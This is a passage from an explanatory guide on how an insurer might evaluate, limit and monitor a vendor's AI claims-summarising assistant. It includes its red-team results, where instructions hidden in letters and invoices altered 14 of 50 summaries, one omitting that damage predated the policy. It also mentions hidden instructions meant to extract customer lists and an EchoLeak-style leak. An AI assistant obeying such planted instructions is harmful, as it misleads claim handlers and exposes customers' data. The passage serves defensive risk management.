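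Due diligence works less well when the AI is part of a product the buyer already depends on. The council reports that some hospitals discovered AI features in medical devices and record systems only when they made an inventory, because the features had arrived in updates and nobody had assessed them. The buyer can ask the vendor to switch such a feature off. If the vendor refuses and changing supplier is too expensive, the buyer can realistically only accept the risk or complain together with other customers.

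### Limits on use

The most reliable limit is least privilege, which means giving a product only the access it needs for its task. The claims assistant needs one customer's record at a time. When a handler opens a claim, the insurer's own software can fetch that record and send it to the assistant with the documents, so the assistant is given no tool for searching the database. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to list every customer in the same street, the assistant cannot obtain the list. The insurer should also display the summary as plain text, without links or images, to prevent a leak like EchoLeak.

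Least privilege does not protect the summary itself, because a claimant can still try to make the assistant leave out an awkward fact. The safeguard is a handler who reads the documents and has enough time and authority to disagree with the summary. A handler who has to finish a claim every five minutes will end up approving whatever the assistant writes.

Buyers should also control which model version they use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of tested and approved versions, and testing each new version before adding it. For a hosted product, the buyer's software can raise an alarm when the version number is not on the register, but this depends on the vendor reporting the number honestly.

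The insurer can monitor the assistant by tracking how often handlers correct its summaries. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a high rate of overrides, where staff reject a model's result, was often a sign that the model needed revision. If handlers usually correct 4 per cent of summaries and the rate rises to 9 per cent, the model or the claims have probably changed. A fall to almost nothing could mean that the assistant has improved, or that handlers have stopped reading the documents. The insurer can find out by adding a few summaries with deliberate errors to the queue each month and counting how many the handlers catch, as long as somebody corrects the missed ones before any payment.

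Finally, the buyer needs a working replacement in case the product fails. Without the assistant, each claim takes 30 minutes, so the insurer needs 40 handlers, each spending six hours a day on claims, to process 480 claims a day. With the assistant, it needs 27. If the insurer cuts its staff to 27 and the assistant then fails, they can process only 324 claims a day, and the backlog reaches 1,560 claims after ten working days. A second vendor's assistant could take over, but the insurer would have to test it in advance and check that it does not use the same base model or host. The insurer can check whether its replacement plan is realistic by working without the assistant for one day every few months.

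### The insurer's decision

Suppose the vendor answers all the questions, provides its bill of materials and produces the records for a dataset within a day. But its security report does not cover the host, and its outside audit dealt with the previous version. It can trace its own fine-tuning data but knows only what the developer has published about the base model's training.

The insurer tries the assistant on 600 past claims and finds three summaries that leave out something that affects the payment. Calculated as in the earlier tests, the true rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent, or about 1,550 claims a year. Two senior handlers then reread the same claims and find that their colleagues originally missed something comparable in nine. Twelve errors in total are too few to prove that the assistant is better, but it does not seem worse on ordinary claims.

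Specialists spend five days trying to alter the assistant's summaries by hiding instructions in letters and invoices. Of their last 50 attempts, 14 change the summary. In one case, the summary leaves out the fact that the damage happened before the policy began. The insurer has to assume that a determined claimant can control what the assistant writes.

The insurer therefore decides against automatic rejections, because the assistant could wrongly refuse a claim that no person had read. Automatic payments are more tempting, since paying the 48,000 claims under £500 (about 40 per cent of the total) without a handler would save another 16,000 hours, worth £480,000 a year. Handlers could check one automatic payment in 20. If a fraudster submitted 60 false claims, handlers would have about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one, by which time the insurer would have lost up to £30,000.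 The insurer might accept that loss, but if a sentence that fools the assistant spread online and 1,000 customers used it on the same day, it could pay out up to £500,000 before anyone finished the first check. Automatic payments would need a daily limit and a delay before the money leaves, and the insurer decides to reconsider them after a year.

The insurer buys only the summaries, on a one-year contract. Handlers make every decision, and for payments above £5,000 a second person reads the original documents without seeing the summary. The vendor agrees to receive one record at a time, never to train on customers' data, and to report incidents within 48 hours of the host noticing them. It refuses to let the insurer reject updates but will keep each old version running for 60 days. The insurer accepts this because it is keeping all 40 handlers for the first year and can stop using the assistant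 at any time.

Checking 300 random claims a month at half an hour each takes 1,800 hours a year and costs £54,000. The tests and legal work cost another £80,000. These precautions reduce the first year's benefit, after the vendor's fee, from £400,000 to £266,000. All of that benefit is handlers' time, which the insurer has to put to good use. If the vendor had insisted on access to all 900,000 records, or had refused to name its host or announce changes, the insurer should have gone on reading claims by hand.

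In the seventh month the vendor gives notice that it will switch to a different base model. The insurer treats this almost as a new purchase. It asks for an updated bill of materials, brings the specialists back for two days and runs both versions on the same 300 claims. The old version leaves out something important in one summary and the new version in six. A difference of that size could arise by chance, but is unlikely to, so the insurer stays on the old version, tests another 600 claims and asks the vendor what changed. If the insurer has no satisfactory answer when the 60 days run out, it will switch the assistant off.
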